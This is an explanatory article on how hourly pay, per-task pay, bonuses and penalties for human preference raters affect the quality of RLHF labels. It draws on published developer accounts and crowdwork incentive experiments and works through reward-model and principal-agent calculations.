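# Incentives for human raters in preference data collection: how bonuses and penalties affect label quality

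## What do preference raters produce, and why might their pay change it?

Preference data records people's choices between answers from a large language model, a program that learns to write from very large collections of text. Companies that build chatbots on these models pay raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers) to read a prompt, compare two answers and mark the better one. Each choice is a preference label. Developers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people preferred. A company can pay raters a flat rate, add a bonus for good work or dock money for bad work, and the pay scheme may affect how carefully raters read.

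AI systems now supply some of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that many teams new to the method use AI feedback and skip human data, and that outsiders do not know the balance between the two in the latest models. Anthropic still uses human raters. Its system card for the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that data platform workers do for the company.

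### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a prompt from the public dataset HelpSteer, "What is the history of the bed?", with two answers. The first describes platforms of wood and stone, then feather mattresses, then water beds. The second is longer and covers prehistoric mats of leaves, then beds in Egypt and Greece, and finally futons. Liu and colleagues chose the pair because they could not say which answer is better.

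A rater reads a pair of texts and clicks on one. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, the rater converses with the model, chooses between two possible replies, and can add notes or a general rating. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce this rating to A or B before training. The label is relative, so the chosen answer may be wrong, as Lambert points out, as long as it is less wrong than the other one.

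The labels then train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. Most developers tie scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of about 2.2 gives it 90%.

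*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model of the kind. OpenAI first trained a language model on answers that people had written. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Training on these pairs raised the reward model's score for the preferred answer relative to the other, sharply where the model had the order wrong and hardly at all where it already scored the preferred answer far higher. In the last step, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's starting behaviour. Raters labelled none of these answers, so a rater's habits on questions about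 beds can affect answers on subjects that no rater judged. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, but it needs the same labels.

### A rater who sometimes flips a coin

The usual account of this process takes it for granted that the rater read the answers. Liu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model a rater judges a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the items with care and settles the rest by coin flip. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers answer 1. Then the chance that the label favours answer 1 is

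η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Suppose the second answer about beds drifted into advice on buying a mattress, so that nine in ten careful raters preferred the first (p = 0.9). If raters take care over 60% of their items (η = 0.6) and flip a coin on the rest, the first answer wins with probability 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Out of 100 labels on such pairs, 26 go to the worse answer. Of those, 6 come from careful raters who prefer it and 20 from coin flips. Another 20 coin flips land on the first answer and look like careful work.

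Coin flips of this sort shrink the gap between the two answers but do not reverse their order. A reward model that fits the 74% exactly scores the first answer 1.05 higher than the second, whereas careful labels alone would have put it 2.20 higher. Finding out how much this harms the finished model requires experiments. For the original pair of answers, p is close to one half, so the formula gives about one half whatever η is, and a careful rater's labels are statistically almost indistinguishable from coin flips.

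The model is theoretical, and its paper describes it as simplified. It assumes that every item is equally likely to be read carefully and that careless errors don't favour any particular kind of answer. Real careless errors may well do so. Lambert lists biases that are common in preference data, including preferences for longer answers and for answers with better openings. A hurried rater who always picks the longer text makes a systematic error, and collecting more labels from that rater will not average it out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two feedback datasets was systematic. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. People are inconsistent for reasons other than haste, so this figure does not measure low effort, but it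 is evidence against treating all unreliable labels as random.

### Moral hazard

Careful reading takes time and attention from the rater, while most of the benefit goes to the company. The company cannot observe that care directly, because a considered judgment and a random choice are recorded as the same click. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party cannot see what the other chooses to do, and the party choosing does not bear the full consequences of a bad choice.

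Comparing raters with one another doesn't show how careful they are either, at least not alone. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally clear, the effort model can explain this rate in two ways. The raters may always be careful, and so need no extra incentive, but work on pairs where careful raters split 84 to 16. Or they may need an extra incentive because they are careful only two-thirds of the time, on pairs where all careful raters would agree.

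The standard tool for such problems is the principal-agent model. The principal, here the company, first offers a contract that bases payment on what the company can measure. The agent, here the rater, accepts if the job is worth at least as much as the alternatives, then chooses the level of effort that leaves them best off. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the rater weighs the value of the money against the burden of effort, which rises more steeply near perfection, so moving from 95% careful to 96% is harder than the same step lower down. The company weighs the value of better labels against the wage bill.

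Under a flat rate per label, no part of the payment depends on η, so the model's rater makes the least effort possible and labels every pair at random. This is a prediction of the model, not an observation of raters. Liu and colleagues do not presume bad intentions, and they name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary sources of poor labels. The model does show that a bonus or penalty must depend on a measurement that improves when the rater takes more care. To get one, a company might hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, or show the same pair twice and check whether the rater makes the same choice. *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls research on such incentives annotation mechanism design and notes that most of it assumes a pool of contracted professionals.

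### Effort, skill and honest disagreement

Payment for measured care acts directly on effort. A label can disappoint the company for at least two other reasons.

One reason raters mislabel answers is lack of skill. A prompt in HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain group of integers, a problem in number theory. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A rater who has never studied number theory can read that answer carefully and still miss the mistake. A bonus would not give this rater the missing knowledge. Higher pay might attract or keep people who have it, but that changes who does the work, which a company can also do by testing applicants, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

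The other is disagreement in which no rater has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which took the number-theory example from HelpSteer2, studied that dataset and MultiPref, both of which collect several raters' judgments of each pair. Excluding ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and people differ in how much detail they want. Length was a factor in 38% of the disagreements that the team classified in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Vague prompts accounted for about a fifth in each. The team concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater error.

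This is direct evidence from preference data and a good reason not to fine raters for being in the minority. It is weaker evidence of how much effort raters put in. The classification relies on people reading a sample of contested pairs, 50 from each dataset in the final check, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Their list of causes also does not include raters who did not read the answers, so a random choice on the necklace pair could easily have been recorded as a dispute about length.

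The three causes are not always separable. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, then gave unrelated answers when asked again months later. A conscientious rater with no view on the history of beds must still click on something, and the choice will look random. Paying that rater more cannot create a preference. Raters may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater can therefore be consistent while answering a different question from the one the company intended, in which case clearer instructions would help more than a bonus. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement in language data generally, also treats task design as a separate source, alongside the material and the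 rater.

### What counts as a good label

A company that wants to pay for quality has to define it, and for preference labels the definition depends on why the company is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or a community's views. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave, and the designers accept that decision even where they disagree with it.

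Coyne discusses how to choose, instruct and check raters, and how to combine their labels. The last column below extends the argument to pay.

| Role of the rater | Example from Coyne | A good label | What pay could reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The one the designers would have given | Agreement with the designers' own labels |
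| Gives evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | The true one | Accuracy on items with known answers |
| Gives evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | An honest report from a member of a representative group | Honest reporting, whether or not the majority agrees |
| Exercises authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | The rater's own considered decision | Time and care, whichever way the decision goes |

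In the worked case above, 6 of every 100 labels came from careful raters who preferred the less popular answer. Whether these labels are mistakes depends on what raters are meant to do. If they are meant to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers side with the majority, the 6 labels are mistakes and the company should not reward them. If raters are meant to show what a population thinks, the same labels are accurate data, and a scheme that discourages them makes a 90–10 split look unanimous. The effort model fits the second reading, because Liu and colleagues treat each careful label as a random draw from the population's preferences. A careful rater in the minority has therefore done as well as one in the majority.

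Companies have taken both approaches. Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and screened applicants partly by agreement with their own rankings. A team at Anthropic, also in 2022, let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. A bonus for matching the designers' labels would have suited OpenAI's project but damaged Anthropic's. Coyne similarly argues that a company that wants community standards undermines that aim if it removes raters for disagreeing with the designers. Such a bonus has a milder form of the same effect, because raters who disagree keep their jobs but earn less.

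Instructions often don't specify whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. When the instructions are unclear, the pay scheme is likely to determine which standards raters use. Raters who earn more for agreeing with the designers have a reason to work out what the designers like, even if the company meant to ask what the raters themselves prefer.

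## How are preference raters paid?

Most published pay schemes for raters set base pay by the hour or by the task. Some add a bonus or limit the paid time per task, and some feedback comes from people who are not paid.

### What each form of pay rewards

A hypothetical rater can compare two answers in 3 minutes by skimming them, or in 10 minutes by reading closely and checking doubtful claims. Ten minutes is realistic for hard material, and was the average in *WebGPT* (2021), where Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to answer questions using web pages. One company offers the rater $20 an hour, and another offers $2 a comparison. The table adds two variations on the hourly offer.

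| Pay rule | Hourly wage at 3 minutes each | Hourly wage at 10 minutes each | Company's cost per 3-minute comparison | Company's cost per 10-minute comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour | $20 | $20 | $1.00 | $3.33 |
| $2 a comparison | $40 | $12 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $20 an hour, at most 5 paid minutes per comparison | $20 | $10 | $1.00 | $1.67 |
| $20 an hour plus 50 cents a comparison | $30 | $23 | $1.50 | $3.83 |

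Paying $2 a comparison and paying $20 an hour give the same wage when a comparison takes 6 minutes. A rater paid by the comparison who slows from 3 minutes each to 10 earns $28 less an hour. Hourly pay removes that loss, but it rewards time at the screen rather than care. A rater who skims for 3 minutes and looks at a phone for 7 still earns $20 an hour, and the company pays $3.33 for each skimmed comparison. Neither wage depends directly on η, the rater's level of care.

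The time cap turns hourly pay into a flat $1.67 per task for slow raters, however long they read. The 50-cent bonus restores some of the incentive to hurry, because skimming then pays $7 an hour more than reading. These conclusions rest only on pay calculations, so they don't show how raters actually behave.

Under per-task pay, the hourly wage also changes when the task does. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, earned $0.81 for each game they played with a language model, plus a bonus if the game succeeded. The researchers aimed for $15 an hour. The wage was about $13 overall but nearer $23 by the end, when the model had become fairly good at the game. The data came from people interacting with a model, not from preference labels.

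*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) paid its preference raters a fixed sum per session, set so that someone working at the median speed of a pilot group would earn $15 an hour. The researchers paid $7.50 for one experiment and $3.75 for another, after noticing that people finished in about half the time without a lesson on how to judge. Pay based on the median speed leaves roughly half of such a group earning less than the target wage.

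One remedy is to top up low earners. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers paid crowdworkers per task, estimated their hourly wages with a timing script and manually added bonuses for those who earned less than $15 an hour. If the company offering $2 a comparison guaranteed $20 an hour in the same way, the careful rater would earn $20 an hour instead of $12, while the skimmer would still earn $40.

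A bonus can instead depend on accuracy. For *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), researchers paid workers $4.25 for a 30-minute session plus 2 cents for every correct label, up to $1.58. A worker who labelled everything correctly could add 37% to the flat payment. The task was a different kind of labelling, in which the researchers knew the correct label, whereas many preference pairs have no correct label.

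Unpaid feedback comes mostly from users. Lambert's examples are Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications. Arena's visitors have no financial reason to hurry or to vote carefully. Volunteers have also built whole datasets. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) judged one of these, Open Assistant, to be low quality, which they attributed to both the weak models that wrote the answers and the limited checks on contributors.

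### What developers have disclosed

The fullest accounts of how AI developers paid preference raters date from 2020 to 2022. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes raters who compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The team hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, and paid an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. New raters went through paid training, and the team kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers. It later dismissed the lowest performers. Raters could not raise their wage by rushing, but they could lose the work by being slow or by disagreeing with the researchers too often. Selecting raters for agreement may have helped little, since leaving out the labels of those with poorer agreement did not improve the reward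 model.

Nakano and colleagues also paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour, after a paid trial in which they checked each contractor's work by hand. Ten contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 from the labelling company Surge AI supplied the rest. Five people produced about half of the total, so the project depended heavily on how a few contractors responded to their pay. The team asked contractors whether they had found shortcuts for working faster. Most survey respondents thought the pay was fair, but the survey excluded anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks.

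Ouyang and colleagues recruited raters for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own rankings. Their appendix on data collection reports the raters' opinion of their pay but no wage or bonus rule. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 17 agreed or strongly agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral, though raters who are satisfied with their pay may still skim.

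*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is the most informative account because it describes a project that used both hourly and per-task pay. About 30 "select" workers did the priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and were paid by the hour, while the others came from MTurk and were paid per task. In a typical week the MTurk workers produced 80 to 85% of this group's comparisons, or four to nearly six times as many per person. Bai and colleagues attributed this to MTurk workers opting in to more tasks and to pay that "incentivized quicker conversations". The team found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, where it could pay by the hour.

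Anthropic raised its per-task pay on MTurk when a slower model made the task longer, and it often paid bonuses to workers who ran into technical problems. Those bonuses made up for lost time and did not reward better labels. To choose its MTurk workers, the team first identified about 20 people who had together produced some 80% of the early data, then judged how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. This method may have favoured speed, because the most prolific workers under per-task pay probably include many of the fastest.

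These accounts rarely include actual wages. One exception is *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), an Anthropic-led study in which people answered difficult questions with a model's help. Surge AI recruited and trained the participants and paid them at least $20 an hour for active work. They were not labelling preferences, but Surge AI also supplied preference raters.

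The chip maker NVIDIA has since released several preference datasets with less detail about pay. *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) both state that Scale AI bases pay on factors including the project, the expertise required and regional living costs, and lists it on its platform, but neither gives a figure. HelpSteer3, the 2025 dataset, involved more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues again describe pay only in general terms, but they give more detail about selection and checks. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice, which makes random choices harder to hide whatever the pay.

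Machine learning papers often don't report how labellers were paid. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 papers that applied machine learning to data newly labelled by people. Of these, 31 gave no information on compensation, ten rewarded labellers with authorship, and four used volunteers or stated that they paid nothing.

### Intermediaries and experts in 2026

Many raters work for an intermediary rather than for the company that trains the model. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, pays contractors per task. Sama, an outsourcing firm, paid one employee in Nairobi about $230 a month before tax for night shifts on Meta's AI products.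 Assuming 22 eight-hour shifts a month, that is about $1.30 an hour. Her case concerns data work in general, not preference labelling.

When a developer buys preference data through a vendor, the vendor has a separate contract with its raters. Lambert describes a small deal of this kind, worth about $500,000, in which the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. A developer might pay the vendor a fixed price per comparison while the vendor pays its raters by the hour, or the reverse, and so know little about the raters' incentives.

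The choice of vendor may affect the labels too. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters most often called one answer clearly better, while the multilingual raters, supplied by the language company Translated, gave labels that clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

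Advertised rates for experts are far above those in the older studies. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cited Bloomberg's figures of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

Advertised rates for the same kind of work can differ widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Medians for English-language work ranged from $12 to $160. Part of the gap must come from differences between jobs, since one category includes doctors, lawyers and accountants,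 and the listings cover many kinds of AI training work. The listings also show offers rather than earnings, and a rater who receives few tasks will earn little even at a high rate.

### Is hourly pay better?

Mercor is a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Its undated customer guide, *Incentive Structures*, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. Mercor argues that per-task pay encourages raters to hurry and to pick short, easy tasks, and that the price needs recalculating whenever the instructions change. It accepts that hourly raters have no financial reason to work efficiently, so it recommends hiring good people and watching for anyone who takes unusually long.

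Mercor takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so it earns more when they work longer hours or at higher rates. Its guide acknowledges that vendors paid this way may recommend over-qualified people, but gives no measurements to support its case for hourly pay.

There is good evidence that per-task prices need to be recalculated as models change. Anthropic had to raise its per-task rate for slower models, and wages drifted from the $15 target for workers who played games with a steadily improving model. Companies can correct for this with a timing script, but then they have to measure hours anyway.

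Raters who are paid a flat rate per pair earn more per hour on easy pairs. At $2 a pair, a rater earns $40 an hour on pairs that take 3 minutes and $12 an hour on pairs that take 10, so a rater who is free to skip will skip the hard ones. If the company assigns every pair and allows no skipping, the rater can only raise their hourly pay by hurrying.

There is less evidence that hourly pay produces better preference labels. Bai and colleagues agree with Mercor about speed and conversation quality, but nobody randomly assigned their workers to pay schemes, and Upwork and MTurk may attract different people. Anthropic kept using both platforms because MTurk workers generated data much faster.

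Raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time in the summarisation project and 74% in WebGPT, which both paid by the hour, and about 63% of the time in Anthropic's data, where pay was mostly per task. Differences other than pay could account for the whole gap. The summarisation team selected raters for agreement and the WebGPT team monitored it, while Anthropic did neither, and the tasks also differed.

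Hourly pay is still the more sensible default where pairs vary a lot in difficulty, because raters don't lose money by reading the long ones. But it needs a separate check on idling, such as the speed standard that Stiennon and colleagues applied. Mercor also lists hybrids, including the time cap and the per-task bonus in the table above, and pay that varies with quality. It warns that quality-based pay requires an objective quality rating and will probably lead to disputes. Such a rating is hard to produce for preference labels.

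### Undisclosed bonus rules

Very little is public about the bonuses paid to raters who produce preference data for today's frontier models. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Job advertisements list base rates, but a rater's income may also depend on measured performance, through formulas that remain private. Kings Korodi, co-founder of an advocacy group for data workers in Nairobi, told Arends that productivity metrics and accuracy scores directly shape workers' income stability and continued employment.

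*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), an academic dataset for testing language models in many languages, gives its full payment formula in an appendix. Contributors supply question-answer pairs and choose between money and co-authorship. The base rate is $0.50 a pair for 300 to 500 pairs and $0.60 for 501 to 800. The higher rate applies to every pair delivered, so before bonuses, 500 pairs earn $250 and 501 earn $300.60. Beyond 2,000 pairs, the payment drops to $50 for each additional 1,000, or 5 cents a pair. There are bonuses for awkward source material and for covering several subjects, but the formula has no term for accuracy.

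Although this is not preference labelling, the published formula shows that a contributor with 490 pairs has a strong reason to find 11 more, whatever their quality. Outsiders cannot check the bonus rules for a frontier model's preference raters in this way.

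## Do bonuses make labels more accurate?

Bonuses for accurate work improve some kinds of labelling, usually by a small margin, and make no measurable difference to others. Developers keep their bonus rules private, so the evidence comes from published experiments, most of which randomly assigned workers to pay schemes. The workers proofread articles, sorted photographs or rated tweets. None chose between two answers from a language model, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

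### More pay and pay for quality

One of the earliest results comes from Mason and Watts's *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009). In two experiments on MTurk, people who were paid more did more work but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. But a quota system, which pays for reaching a set target, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate.

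*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested accuracy bonuses on 1,000 MTurk workers, who proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling errors. Everyone received a base payment of $0.50. Some workers heard nothing about a bonus, some got an extra $1 regardless of performance, and some could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. Under ordinary MTurk conditions, workers with the conditional bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus (p = 0.042, one-sided).

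The unconditional dollar also led workers to find 1.3 more errors, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues explain that MTurk customers can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and hurts their reputation. Workers therefore see even a flat payment as dependent on quality, and a larger one gives them more to lose. To test this, the researchers promised half the workers their base payment if they found a single error, and placed an error near the top of each article. Among workers with no bonus, those with the promise found 1.5 fewer errors.

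The promise made no significant difference to workers with the conditional bonus. Adding the two gaps together suggests that the bonus made a difference of nearly 3 errors when the base payment was guaranteed, but only 1.3 when workers feared rejection. The conditional bonus also cost less than paying everyone more, at an average total of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50.

Like the workers who feared rejection, many preference raters face consequences for poor work. OpenAI's summarisation team, for instance, dismissed its lowest-performing raters. If raters already take care because they want to keep the job, a bonus has less room to improve their accuracy.

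### What a worker weighs up

Ho and colleagues changed the principal-agent model to include what workers believe about their chances of being paid. In their version, a worker who produces work of quality q expects a benefit of

U(q) = w × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here w is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the worker's cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses, which may be wrong. The worker picks the quality that makes U largest.

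Suppose a worker can earn a 50-cent base payment and a $1 bonus, and can either skim or work carefully. The worker believes that care raises the chance of receiving the base payment from 90% to 100%, and the chance of the bonus from 30% to 80%. Care then adds an expected 5 cents in base pay and 50 cents in bonus pay. If the worker needs at least 30 cents to justify the extra effort, the bonus makes care worthwhile. If the worker needs only 2 cents, they would have been careful anyway and the company has wasted its money. If the worker needs 80 cents, the bonus is too small to justify the effort.

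Workers' beliefs about how bonuses are awarded matter as much as the amounts. If a worker thinks the checking is arbitrary and that they have a 50% chance of a bonus whether or not they label carefully, a bonus of any size gives them no reason to work harder.

### Whether effort can change the answer

How much extra effort improves answers varies by task. Ho and colleagues tested a $1 bonus on four tasks, each with a base payment of $0.50. They recorded how long people took and checked whether slower workers in the flat-pay group did better.

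| Task | Condition for the $1 bonus | Extra accuracy per extra minute, flat pay | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Find 75% of the errors others found | 0.42 errors | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | Judge 80% of pairs correctly | 0.17 pairs | More correct than under any other pay scheme tested |
| Transcribing handwriting | Get 90% of words right in one of two images | No significant relationship | None overall |
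| Transcribing accented speech | Get 80%, 85% or 90% of words right in half the clips | No significant relationship | None at any of the three levels |

The bonuses probably failed for different reasons in the two tasks. Workers transcribing handwriting already got 95.2% of words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. On the harder of the two images, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the audio task, workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of words right, so they had plenty of room to improve, but they seem to have been unable to make out the accents, however hard they listened.

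This fits Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which performance pay helped on tasks where effort improves results, such as memory and clerical work. Ho and colleagues' own comparison covers only four tasks, and the link between time and accuracy is a correlation, so slower workers may simply be more conscientious. Still, companies can cheaply run the same comparison before introducing a bonus by paying a small group a flat rate and seeing whether the people who take longer do better work.

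Only some preference pairs would pass this test. A rater who reads both answers in full may notice an invented citation that they would miss by skimming. But a rater who has never studied number theory will miss the flaw in the Sieve of Eratosthenes answer however slowly they read, much like the workers who could not make out the accents.

If the company pays for agreement, raters also gain less from reading close pairs carefully. In the effort model of Liu and colleagues, a coin flip matches the majority of careful raters half the time, and a careful label matches it with probability p. At 10 cents per match, reading carefully raises the expected bonus from 5 cents to 9 on a pair that splits careful raters 90 to 10 (p = 0.9), but only to 5.5 on a pair that splits them 55 to 45 (p = 0.55). Raters would therefore have the least reason to read close pairs carefully, even though those pairs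 often take the longest to judge. This calculation is theoretical and assumes that raters can tell in advance which pairs are close.

### How large the bonus has to be

In another round of the proofreading task, Ho and colleagues offered different workers bonuses of $0.05, $0.50 or $1. The 5-cent bonus had no effect. Across all the amounts, workers found 1.4 more errors for each additional dollar offered, but most of the gain appeared by 50 cents.

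This pattern helps explain why two earlier experiments found little benefit. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes. According to Ho and colleagues, four of the schemes tied pay to performance. They presented the money as either a reward or a penalty, and based it on either an objective measure of quality or agreement with other workers. Of these four, only the penalty for disagreeing with others produced results significantly different from the control group's. The bonuses were 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents, which may have been too little to notice.

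In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) varied the size of the bonus and found no effect on quality or effort. However, their smallest bonus was 4 cents, four times the base payment of 1 cent, and they had no group without a bonus. Workers may therefore have been doing their best at every bonus level.

When workers in the experiment completed two tasks in a row, however, quality and effort rose if the second task had a larger bonus than the first and fell if it had a smaller one. Workers apparently judged each bonus against the one before. A company that starts a labelling project with a generous bonus and later cuts it might therefore get worse labels than if it had offered the smaller bonus from the start, though nobody in this experiment worked for weeks as preference raters do.

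A very small bonus can also be worse than none. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fifty IQ-test questions. A large enough payment for correct answers improved their performance, but a very small one made it worse than no payment did. One explanation is that a token sum replaces the satisfaction of doing well, although psychologists disagree about this.

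### Whether workers understand and believe the rule

Two versions of the proofreading bonus set nearly the same target in different terms. One group of workers could earn $1 by finding at least 5 errors, and another by finding 25% of the errors that other workers found. Each article had 20 errors, so the second target was never more than 5, but the workers did not know that. Those with the percentage target found 1.9 more errors than those with the fixed target.

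Compared with workers who had no bonus, the group with the 25% target found 1.1 more errors, so the group with the fixed target must have found about 0.8 fewer. Ho and colleagues do not report whether that shortfall is significant. If it is real, the offer of a bonus made the work worse because workers could see how little they needed to do to earn it. The fixed-target workers did not stop reading earlier in the article, so they may have read less attentively throughout.

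Very demanding targets did not work well either. Workers who had to find every error that others found to earn a bonus did not do significantly better than workers without a bonus, perhaps because some thought the target was out of reach and gave up. Targets of 25% and 75% gave similar results, so a company does not need to find the perfect level.

The workers in these experiments could see the condition for the bonus before they started, and the researchers had no history of withholding payment from them. A preference rater's bonus may instead depend on a quality score that an intermediary calculates with an unpublished formula. The model of Ho and colleagues implies that such a bonus will have less effect if raters cannot tell whether care improves their score.

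### Clear instructions compared with a bonus

The experiment most similar to ordinary data labelling for AI tested instructions and pay together. In *The Economics of Human Oversight*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) recruited 307 people through Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. A third were given one vague sentence saying that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Another third had precise rules, including a maximum step of 2 cm and a handrail on every ramp, and the rest had an incomplete version of these rules. Within each group, half could earn a £3 bonus if 8 out of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct.

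Average accuracy was 78.2% without the bonus and 80.1% with it. Clear rules had a much larger effect. People given precise rules got 85.5% of labels right, compared with 75% for those given a vague sentence. Laux and colleagues describe this as a 14% improvement, which is the relative increase. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, or 10.0 after they adjusted for other differences between people.

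The bonus worked best alongside clear rules, where accuracy reached about 87%. Since the bonus and no-bonus groups were almost equal in size, people with the rules but no bonus must have scored about 84%. The bonus had no significant effect in the other two instruction groups, which makes sense if some errors came from misunderstanding the question. The researchers had labelled the photographs according to the precise rules. Someone working from the vague sentence would not learn the handrail rule from being offered £3, so they could look carefully at a ramp without a handrail, decide that a wheelchair user could manage it, and still be marked wrong.

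These errors were also more common for entrances with barriers. People given the vague sentence labelled only 60% of those entrances correctly, compared with at least 86% of the barrier-free ones. Collecting more labels with the same instructions would therefore repeat the mistake rather than average it out. A preference rater who has to judge which answer is more "helpful", without being told what that means, faces much the same problem.

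People who could earn the bonus spent 3.15 seconds on each photograph, 26% longer than the others, but the extra time made little difference to accuracy. In the regression by Laux and colleagues, which uses the logarithm of time, a 1% increase in time improves accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points. They mistakenly write that it improves accuracy by 3.8 points, which is the gain from spending about 2.7 times as long. The extra time linked to the bonus in the regression accounts for about 0.8 points of accuracy. A further 1.0 point linked to the bonus is unrelated to time and not statistically significant.

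One reason for the weak effect may be that the bonus depended partly on luck. A rater who has a 78.2% chance of getting each label right has a 62% chance of getting at least 8 right in a sample of 10. At 80.1% accuracy, that chance is 68%. The improvement raises the expected payout from the £3 bonus by only 17 pence.

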